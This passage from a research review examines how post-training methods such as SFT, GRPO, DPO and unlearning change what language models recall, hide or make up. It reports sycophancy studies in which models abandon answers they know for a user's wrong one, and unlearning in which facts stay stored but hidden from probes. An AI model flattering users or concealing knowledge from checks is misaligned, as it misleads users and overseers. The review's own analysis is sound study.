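Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, keeps replacing them with new ones, and makes the wrong ones less likely. Zhang and colleagues varied these features separately while keeping the training questions the same.

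| Method | Training text | Correct answers out of 208 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference answers | 2 | 0.96% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, sampled once | The original model's correct answers | 5 | 2.40% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, resampled for each batch | The current model's correct answers | 20 | 9.62% |
| GRPO, sampled once | All of the original model's answers | 7 | 3.37% |
| GRPO, resampled on each pass | All answers from a recent version | 16 | 7.69% |
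| GRPO, resampled before each update | All of the current model's answers | 21 | 10.1% |

Most of the improvement came from on-policy sampling, which draws new answers from the model as it trains. A model that rarely succeeds at first has few correct answers to learn from. As it improves, it answers more questions correctly, and those answers become new training examples. A dataset sampled only once, before training, would not include them.

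Imitating another model's reasoning didn't have the same effect. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses scored 37.5% on direct medical questions, compared with 48.2% for a reasoning model of the same size and family. Zhang and colleagues read 40 of the imitating model's wrong responses. In about 80%, it wrote words such as "wait" as if reconsidering, but never really gave up its first guess.

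The two studies disagree about how much training against wrong answers helps. *Beyond Reasoning* attributes part of GRPO's advantage over rejection fine-tuning to making wrong answers less likely. Its evidence is that rejection fine-tuning, which ignores wrong answers, gained only 6.6 points for Llama on Natural Questions, while GRPO gained 16.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that wrong answers contribute little, since the two methods did almost equally well in their experiment.

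However, with only 208 test questions, their data are compatible with GRPO being anywhere from 3.9 points worse to 4.8 points better. A 4.8-point improvement would be nearly half of its gain, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

Differences in the training setups could also have affected the results. For rejection fine-tuning, *Beyond Reasoning* resampled answers only once per pass, while Zhang and colleagues resampled for every batch. *Beyond Reasoning* also kept one correct answer per question, so easy and hard questions counted equally, whereas GRPO gives rare successes more weight. Zhang and colleagues trained only on questions the model had failed, so this weighting would have mattered less. A fair test would give rejection fine-tuning the same weights and fresh samples as GRPO and leave out only the wrong answers.

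Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset most resembles the methods that did badly in these studies. RLHF keeps sampling from the current model, so it could improve recall in the same way as GRPO if its reward model can recognize the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that it can, because ranking answers by asking a model whether each was true consistently worked better than ranking them by the model's probability of writing them. But both studies of reinforcement learning used answer keys, so neither tests whether a learned reward model would improve recall.

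### Recalling by writing

The clearest evidence that recall can improve without new facts comes from an experiment with no training. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman et al.) compares how three models answer simple factual questions with and without a written chain of reasoning. The weights are the same in both cases, so any extra correct answers must come from what the model has already stored, or from better guesses based on it. Reasoning raised pass@k in every comparison, and nearly doubled it at some values of k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA.

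Part of the benefit of reasoning came from giving the model more text to process. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." and repeated it until it was as long as the original reasoning. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% reached with real reasoning. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

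The content of the reasoning also helped, mainly by bringing up related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without reasoning named the wrong person. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that revealed the answer, put the remaining facts in the prompt and turned reasoning off. The model still answered correctly, but it failed when they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length.

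False facts in the reasoning made correct answers less likely. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of that gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

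In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tried to train this kind of reasoning by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on questions from TriviaQA. An answer earned full reward if it exactly matched the reference answer and half if it only contained the reference answer. They measured accuracy by exact match and by "extracted recall", in which another model picks a single answer out of the response and then checks it.

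| Test | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Extracted recall, before | Extracted recall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

Accuracy on Natural Questions tripled when measured by exact match but rose only 4.2 points when measured by extracted recall. Most of the apparent gain came from giving answers in the expected form. The remaining improvement was statistically significant on every test except SimpleQA, and it was larger than the improvement from supervised fine-tuning on the original model's successful reasoning.

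The reasoning changed surprisingly little. Its average length rose from 94 tokens to 107, and the trained model often reached the correct answer earlier instead of working through more related facts. Ma and Hewitt write that the model sometimes seems to "just guess more accurately".

### Better recall or better guessing

A model can improve its test score by guessing better, without recalling anything. Suppose a test asks for many people's occupations, and most of those people are politicians. A model that learns to answer "politician" whenever it's unsure will score higher, even on people it has never encountered. Removing duplicate facts from the test rules out memorized answers but not this kind of learning.

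The repair rates in *Beyond Reasoning* don't establish whether reinforcement learning recovers stored facts or reinforces correct guesses. An answer that appears in a tenth of a model's samples may be a weakly accessible fact or one of ten plausible guesses, and either would be easier to reinforce than an answer that never appears. Similarly, when a correct answer to a very hard question first appears during training, the model may have guessed it and then learned it from the reward, rather than recalled a stored fact it previously couldn't reach.

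The SFT results are more helpful because SFT trains the model on every reference answer, so it should teach which answers are common at least as well as rewards do. Yet on Natural Questions, SFT slightly lowered Llama's accuracy, while GRPO raised it by 16 points. Guessing common answers better is therefore unlikely to explain most of GRPO's gain. On PopQA, whose questions follow a few fixed templates, SFT raised Llama's accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 7.9 for GRPO, and achieved almost all of GRPO's smaller gain for Qwen. Learning common answers and the expected format may explain much more of the improvement there.

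In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, learning which film genres are common wouldn't help a model name a composer, but 25 of the 208 test questions asked about occupations, religions, sports or countries, where a guess has a fair chance of success. With only 21 correct answers, a few lucky guesses would change the result considerably. The reward also accepted any response that contained a correct answer, so the model could have learned to mention several candidates. Counting the correct answers for each relation and the number of answers offered in each response would show how serious these problems are.

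Reinforcement learning brought no clear improvement on SimpleQA, which is some evidence against the view that it improves recall in general. SimpleQA's answers are hard to guess, so a gain would more likely have reflected better recall than better guessing. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters may have stored too few of these facts, or answered correctly too rarely in training. A larger model would give a better test, since *Thinking to Recall* shows that reasoning can bring out many more correct answers to such questions.

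Calderon and colleagues' method could directly separate recall from guessing. Researchers would first check which facts a model has encoded, then apply reinforcement learning to questions about other facts. If training improves access, it should correct far more wrong answers about encoded facts than about unencoded ones, as reasoning does. Researchers would use questions about invented people to measure how much guessing had improved.

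Better access to stored facts is still the most likely explanation for much of the gain on Natural Questions, with clearer answers and better guesses making up the rest. But reinforcement learning can also change what a model stores. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* found, on TriviaQA and other tasks, that models trained with rewards for correct outcomes also stored their own false statements. Retracting a false statement later in the same response didn't weaken the effect. The effect was strongest for questions that the models seldom answered correctly, the same kind that contributed most to the gains in *Beyond Reasoning*.

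## Whether facts are erased or only left unsaid

Developers also use preference training to stop a model from saying certain things. When this works, the model may have lost the information or may still store it without stating it.

### Toxic text after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a small early language model, write less toxic text, and then looked for what had changed inside it. They focused on the feed-forward blocks. Each block adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state x:

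output = Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = f(x · k_i)

In the model's weights, the vector k_i determines when unit i becomes active, and the vector v_i is what the unit then adds. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments to recognize toxic text, then picked the 128 vectors v_i closest to the probe's direction. Many of them made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final hidden state lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

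DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic vectors. Their cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.99 (1 means they point the same way). Small changes across many earlier layers instead shifted the hidden state x, making the toxic units less active. When the researchers reactivated a few of these units, the score returned to 0.458 without any more training on toxic text.

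This account of the mechanism was too simple. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 Medium and three newer models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Setting the 256 most toxic units in each original model to their average activity after DPO reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and only 2.5% to 16.5% in the others. DPO had slightly changed the activity of units throughout the network, and reproducing at least 85% of the effect in every model required four large groups of them. The vectors v_i had again barely moved, so these results change the account of how DPO suppresses toxicity but don't suggest that DPO removes it.

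DPO may still weaken what a model represents internally. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), new probes trained after ordinary DPO ranked a toxic text above a harmless one 77% of the time. They did so 93% of the time when a probe on the model's hidden states supplied the preferences for DPO.

Toxicity is also an imperfect stand-in for facts. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) points to evidence that models represent the two differently. A model can be rude in thousands of ways, but recalling Anya's birth date depends on one association, which a small change to the weights might destroy.

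### Known answers that a model does not give

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, provides a test with real facts. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions and kept those it reliably answered correctly. The model switched to a wrong answer on 32.8% of them when the user endorsed that answer.

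Chen, Ying and colleagues copied the activations of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, between prompts with and without the user's opinion, much as in causal tracing. Some heads in the first half of the network carried the user's opinion to the end of the prompt. Later heads carried the answer there, and it was the wrong answer if the user had endorsed it. Using only questions on which the model gave in to the user, the researchers then replaced the output of four of the heads that carried the opinion with their output from the prompt without it. The model now gave in on 13.5% of these questions, so it must still have had the information it needed to answer the rest.

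They also compared the instruct model with its base model. For each head, they measured how much copying its output restored the original answer, with 1 meaning full recovery. The ten strongest answer heads averaged almost the same in both models (0.118 and 0.117), while the ten strongest opinion heads averaged 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the instruct model. Post-training apparently left answer retrieval unchanged and amplified the influence of the user's opinion.

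The researchers chose the ten opinion heads that were strongest in the instruct model, so the doubling is probably an overestimate. Across all the early heads, the fitted increase was about a third. The answer heads may not store the facts themselves. All four options are in the prompt, so these heads only have to pass along the chosen one, and the knowledge needed to choose correctly could be elsewhere in the network. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimization.

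In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked models survey questions about values in 16 countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa. On 29 sensitive questions, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model refused 9.3% of the time after SFT, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. When it did answer, its accuracy rose from 0.599 after SFT to 0.670 after DPO, and was 0.667 after reinforcement learning, where 1 means a perfect match with the survey average.

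Across all 26 models in the study, when a model refused a question, the probabilities it gave to the answer options were slightly closer to the survey results than the answers models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690). This makes it unlikely that missing information caused most of the refusals, though it doesn't prove that models held back their best answers, because the refused and answered questions were different.

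### Training on the rejected answer alone

Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as if certain documents had never been in its training data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by minimizing log q(y), the log-probability of the text to be forgotten. But log q(y) has no lower limit, and the updates don't weaken as the text becomes less likely. The model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so it soon starts producing gibberish.

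Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a more stable method based on DPO. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer and leaves out the chosen one:

L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(q(y)/p(y))) = (2/β) log(1 + (q(y)/p(y))^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

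W = 2q(y)^β / (q(y)^β + p(y)^β)

At the start, q equals p and W is 1. With β at 0.1, W is 0.24 once the log-probability has fallen by 20 and 0.013 once it has fallen by 50, so training does little to further lower the probability of text that is already very unlikely. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. As β approaches zero, W stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

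"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" tests its method, NPO, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors, tried to make it forget 10% of them, and compared the result with a model trained only on the other 90%. NPO combined with supervised fine-tuning on the remaining authors was the only method that passed a statistical test of similarity to that comparison model while preserving most of the original model's other abilities. When asked about the forgotten authors, the resulting model gave fluent but false answers.

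Passing the test meant only that it found no significant difference between the two models' outputs. The loss also depends only on the probability of the forgotten text, so it is equally low for a model that has lost an author's birthplace and for one that still stores the birthplace but names another city.

### Whether forgotten facts come back

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal more strictly. If the true answer to a question had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different, which means the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested whether training a model on other facts brings back the unlearned ones.

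In one experiment, researchers made Llama 3 8B forget several sets of facts, one of which gave the years of major 20th-century events. They then retrained it on four fifths of a set and tested it on the rest. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so the retraining could not have taught the model the held-out answers. For facts from pretraining, accuracy on the held-out questions returned to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same retraining. This was true of all three unlearning methods they tested, which did not include NPO.

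Most of the information survived, but the 88% slightly overstates how much, because a model can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. If the original model scored 80% and guessing would give 25%, a recovery to 88% of that score, or 70.4%, would restore about 83% of the margin above guessing.

The results were different for invented people whose birth years the model had learned in fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35%, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to erase. If so, TOFU makes unlearning methods look better than they are, since its facts also come from fine-tuning. Facts that a model learns in post-training may also be easier to erase than those from pretraining.

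In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 models that other researchers had trained to forget part of TOFU. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author and kept only those where the model didn't produce the name. They then translated the model's intermediate hidden states into words and checked whether the name was among the top ten. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches a control model that never trained on those authors and 1 matches the model before unlearning.

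| Unlearning method | Models above the control | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on "I don't know" | 100% | 1.00 |
| DPO, preferring "I don't know" to the true answer | 87% | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained data | 85% | 0.62 |
| NPO | 46% | 0.00 |
| All eight methods | 85% | 0.69 |

Teaching a model to say "I don't know" left the link to the author intact, while training it against the true answer weakened the link. NPO came closest to the control, though 26% of NPO models still scored significantly above it. The score detects the author's name, not the specific fact. Song and colleagues also trained models directly to lower the score. It fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten facts that returned after retraining on other authors rose from 28% to 39%, so the training had made the information harder for this test to detect.

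Other models in the same study seem to have lost the facts. A separate test of the models' internals classed some of those trained with gradient ascent and retained data as shallowly unlearned and others as deeply unlearned. In the shallowly unlearned models, 80% of the facts came back, compared with only 2.5% in the deeply unlearned ones. The settings can therefore matter as much as the method.

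A model can also lose a fact for one kind of question and keep it for another. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, found that NPO cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 72% of its original level on direct questions, but by only 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards from the same kinds of facts. Some of this gap may arise because the backward questions are easier to guess.

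*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally restore forgotten content, and that similarity to that content in sentence structure matters more than similarity in topic. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests a reason. In networks trained on logical clauses, further training on unrelated clauses moved the weights back along the path they had taken during the erasure. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), however, describes an unlearning method after which forgotten facts did not resurface when training continued on data the model was meant to retain.

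### What would show that a fact is gone

A model can retain knowledge even when its outputs no longer reveal it, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When both models then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network that had copied the same outputs learned Korean at about the same rate as the English-only model.

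Korean is a broad skill rather than a single fact, but DPO and NPO also train only on a model's output probabilities, so they could leave stored information in the model in the same way.

Stopping a model from stating a fact it learned in pretraining seems much easier than removing the fact. Ordinary preference training can stop a model from stating something by changing its weights only slightly, while several methods designed to delete facts left most of them recoverable. Preference training that only favours a refusal probably removes even less, although none of these studies tested whether pretrained facts could be recovered after ordinary DPO or RLHF. The difference is smaller for facts learned in fine-tuning, which some methods did appear to erase.

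A direct test would pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with varied biographies of invented people in its data and a control without them. Researchers would then use preference training to make both models decline questions about those people's birth dates. Finally, they would train both to answer such questions for half of the people and test them on the other half. If the model trained on the biographies did better than the control, that would show that preference training had left at least some of the dates in its weights.

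A tie would be weaker evidence, because a model might hide each date separately, in which case learning to state some dates would not make it state the others. In one of Deeb and Roger's experiments, a model was trained to forget particular birth years but keep similar ones. Retraining still raised its accuracy on the forgotten years from 35% to 83%. The test can therefore detect some selective hiding, but it can't rule out every form.

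The surest way to remove a fact is to train a new network. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained randomly initialized networks to copy the outputs of models that had gone through unlearning. The copies relearned the forgotten skills much more slowly than the models they copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on those skills. A new network can learn a fact such as a birth date only from its own training data, so it will lack the date unless the probabilities it copies still reveal it.

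## Why fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts produces false answers

Post-training can stop a model from stating a fact it has stored. It can also make a model state things it has no basis for, even when every answer in the training data is true.

### Schulman's conjecture

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed an explanation in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from it. If the model has already stored the genre of Star Wars, training it to answer "Sci-Fi" teaches it to state what it has stored. But if the title of the film about Han Solo was missing from its pretraining data, training it to answer "Solo" teaches it to give an answer it hasn't stored. The people who write training answers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know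 which facts the model has stored. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model learns to imitate ChatGPT.

Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model fine-tuned on an unfamiliar answer may memorize that one question-answer pair, which does little harm, or may generalize and learn to make things up. Reinforcement learning should avoid the second outcome, because the model writes its own answers and most invented ones score badly.

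Goldberg offered no experiment, and readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that if fine-tuning updates all the weights, the model might store "Solo" as it would have in pretraining. The other was that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models trained with SFT made up facts less often than the base models or the RLHF models. Another reader replied that SFT beat RLHF only at the largest model size, and by a small margin.

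### Four grades of familiarity

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using questions generated from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out which facts were new to Google's PaLM 2-S base model, they asked it each question using ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen solved examples. They collected the greedy answer and 16 sampled answers from each prompt, for a total of 170, and used these to sort the facts into four grades.

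| Grade | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer correct under every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer correct under some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, but some samples correct | 17% |
| Unknown | No correct answer at all | 36% |

Failing 170 times doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the weights. But the fine-tuned models never answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so the label seems accurate for most of them.

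Each training set had 6,142 questions, and Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all. No subject or answer in the training set appeared in the test set, so training could not supply the test answers. Any fall in accuracy had to come mainly from questions the model could answer before training.

The models learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the models had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes the models had learned everything in the training set, and those trained on more Unknown facts did worse. Models trained only on the known examples lost very little accuracy over the same 50 passes, so the length of training alone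 can't explain the decline.

A linear formula described the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of Known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for Unknown examples. If half of the training set is Unknown, learning all of those facts should lower accuracy by 4.15 points. Such a model's measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. The pattern held on seven kinds of question absent from training, though the coefficient for Unknown facts was smaller, at −3.0. For example, learning where obscure places are made the model worse at saying who founded a company.

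Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on a single grade at a time. The table shows accuracy at the early stopping point and after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test questions, early | All test questions, late | HighlyKnown, early | HighlyKnown, late | MaybeKnown, early | MaybeKnown, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 60.1% | 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 69.9% | 68.2% |
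| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% | 59.2% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% | 52.9% | 36.6% |

After long training on Unknown facts alone, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had previously answered correctly under every prompt. Partly known facts were the best to train on. Training on them made accuracy on other partly known facts about ten points higher than training on HighlyKnown facts did, presumably because it gave the model practice at recalling facts that are hard to retrieve. In *Beyond Reasoning*, by contrast, even questions with no correct answer in 128 samples were valuable for reinforcement learning. The difference makes sense, because a reward reinforces a correct answer only after the model has produced it, while SFT trains the model on the answer whether or not the model could have produced it.

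Fine-tuning on partly known facts can still make a model forget others. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts only and then graded all the facts again. Of 34,426 HighlyKnown facts, 9% had dropped to a grade where the greedy answer was never correct. For Llama 3 8B, the figure was only 1%. Training also made some facts more accessible, as 31% of Qwen's WeaklyKnown facts rose to a higher grade although none of them were in the training data. Li and colleagues report that a second round of training on some of the newly accessible facts, mixed with HighlyKnown ones to limit forgetting, increased the knowledge gained by 24%.

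### Losing facts and learning to guess

Gekhman and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model could answer the question correctly before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this definition doesn't separate facts that training has erased from facts that the model still stores but no longer recalls. Schulman described a different problem, in which a model answers questions whose answers it never knew. The main experiment by Gekhman and colleagues can't measure this problem because the training data never included the option of declining to answer.

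In a smaller experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took the training set that was half Unknown and replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the new model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%. The model learned to decline mostly when it would have been wrong, but it also declined some questions it would have gotten right. Further training hardly changed its accuracy on the questions it answered.

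Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked more directly at what models do when they don't know. They start from the observation that an unfamiliar question gives a model little help in predicting its answer. The model can still reduce its training loss by learning which answers are common among unfamiliar examples. The best such blind guess is the single distribution P over answers that minimizes

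Σ L(P, s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, L is the training loss, and s_i is the target answer or the reward function for example i. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would give this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

One experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The training answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions covered all four letters instead, the predictions moved towards an even split among the four.

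They then trained three models on open trivia questions. The first was trained only on true answers, and it was wrong more often as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. The third model's training data had "I don't know" equally often but on randomly chosen questions, and it gave that reply about as often to familiar questions as to unfamiliar ones. Which questions had "I don't know" as their answer in training therefore mattered more than how many did.

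These results are good evidence for Schulman's conjecture, because changing only the answers to unfamiliar examples changed whether the model guessed. But imitating unfamiliar answers isn't the only cause of guessing. Zucchet and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on invented biographies made overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. The overconfidence began as soon as the models learned facts about the people in their training data, before any fine-tuning. The models were still less confident about unseen people than about familiar ones, so they had some information that could have helped them decline to answer.

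### The same test with rewards

Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, using PPO. A correct answer earned 2 and a wrong one −3. Under one reward function, declining also earned −3, and under the other it earned 0. If p is the chance that an answer is correct, the expected reward for answering is

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

This is never below −3, so under the first function guessing is never worse than declining. Under the second, answering has the higher expected reward only if p is above 60%. On unfamiliar questions, models trained with the first function guessed more, and those trained with the second declined more. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't prevent guessing by itself, though Goldberg's argument might suggest that it does. Whether it does depends on how the reward for declining compares with the reward for a wrong answer.

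Reward models have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues trained them to judge whether an answer was correct. When the unfamiliar examples in the training data were all correct answers, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones. When those examples were all wrong answers, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

A reward model's more dangerous error is giving high scores to claims it can't verify, because reinforcement learning will then encourage those claims. Kang and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a reward model on answers sampled from Llama 2 7B, the same model it was built on. Both models were unfamiliar with the same facts, so most of the training examples about those facts were false and had low scores. They compared this "conservative" reward model with one trained on answers from GPT-3.5, using an automated fact-checker to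 count the true statements in text from the language models trained with each.

| Task | SFT | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% true | 53% true | 64% true |
| Film and book plots | 45% true | 54% true | 80% true |

The conservative version produced far fewer false statements and about as many true ones. Some of this advantage may simply be because its reward model was trained on text much like the text it later scored, while the other version's reward model was trained on text written by GPT-3.5.

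### Interference between facts

Fine-tuning may also produce false answers because new facts disturb old ones stored in the same weights. This would explain why a model loses facts it knew well, which learning to guess doesn't obviously explain. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Accuracy didn't collapse when they fine-tuned on a subset of the original people. Mixing some of the original data into fine-tuning helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

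The models' attention patterns hardly changed, which suggested that the damage was in the feed-forward layers. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the main results in a tiny network that had no attention and only had to learn arbitrary associations.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment with newer models and a cleaner test. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Without the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, held-out accuracy ended 11 to 12 points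 lower with the Unknown facts than without them. Losses were larger on MaybeKnown facts, at 18 to 21 points across the three models.

They considered three causes: a general habit of answering without knowing, a lack of storage space, and interference between similar facts. To tell these apart, they taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million facts with realistic names, but by about 4 points after it learned a million with identifiers. A shortage of space should have caused similar losses in both cases.

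Kaplan and colleagues also replaced one or two tokens in the realistic names with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's hidden states for each kind of name were to those for real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
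| Realistic name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector k and each answer a vector u, and a single matrix W links them. The score of answer y for subject x is u_y · W k_x. A training step of size η on a new fact, with subject s and answer a, changes the score of y for an old subject h by

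η [u_y · (u_a − ū)] (k_s · k_h)

Here ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The square brackets contain the push towards the new answer, and the last factor is the similarity between the two subjects. Training the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, and the push is stronger when its vectors for the two places are more similar.

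In this theory, forgetting should increase with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old subject. The similarities in the table don't quite fit this, because the realistic names caused more forgetting even though their product is smaller. It can't exceed 10,000 for 10,000 realistic names, while for a million identifiers it is at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. Much of the measured similarity probably comes from something that all names share and that causes no interference, so predicting how much a model will forget with this theory requires a better measure of overlap.

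The experiment with identifiers also doesn't rule out every kind of guessing habit. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit of guessing should spread equally from both kinds of name. But a model could easily learn to guess only when it sees a string like "Loc_fcfb46ee", since nothing else in its data looks like that. A habit learned from names like Bergadena would be much more likely to affect its answers about Milan.

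### When a whole type of fact is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found evidence that such habits matter. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people supplied the unknown facts.

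When Dang and colleagues replaced all the facts of one type, such as majors, with unknown ones, accuracy on that type fell by more than half for people in the test set. Accuracy on other types and on real Wikidata questions fell by less. They then replaced only some of the majors with unknown ones. Accuracy declined gradually at first if the remaining known majors stayed in the training data. If they removed those known majors, accuracy dropped sharply even with few unknown facts.

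Interference alone doesn't easily explain this, because both versions had the same number of unknown facts. The result makes more sense if the model learns how to answer each type of question. If the names in questions about majors never help the model predict the answer, it may learn to attend less to them. Dang and colleagues found that attention to the name fell along with accuracy. A penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced the errors. On the Wikidata questions, however, accuracy improved even though attention to the name fell further, so attention to the name is only part of the explanation.

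The errors also spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. Performance fell by 16.6% on tasks worded like the training task but with a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

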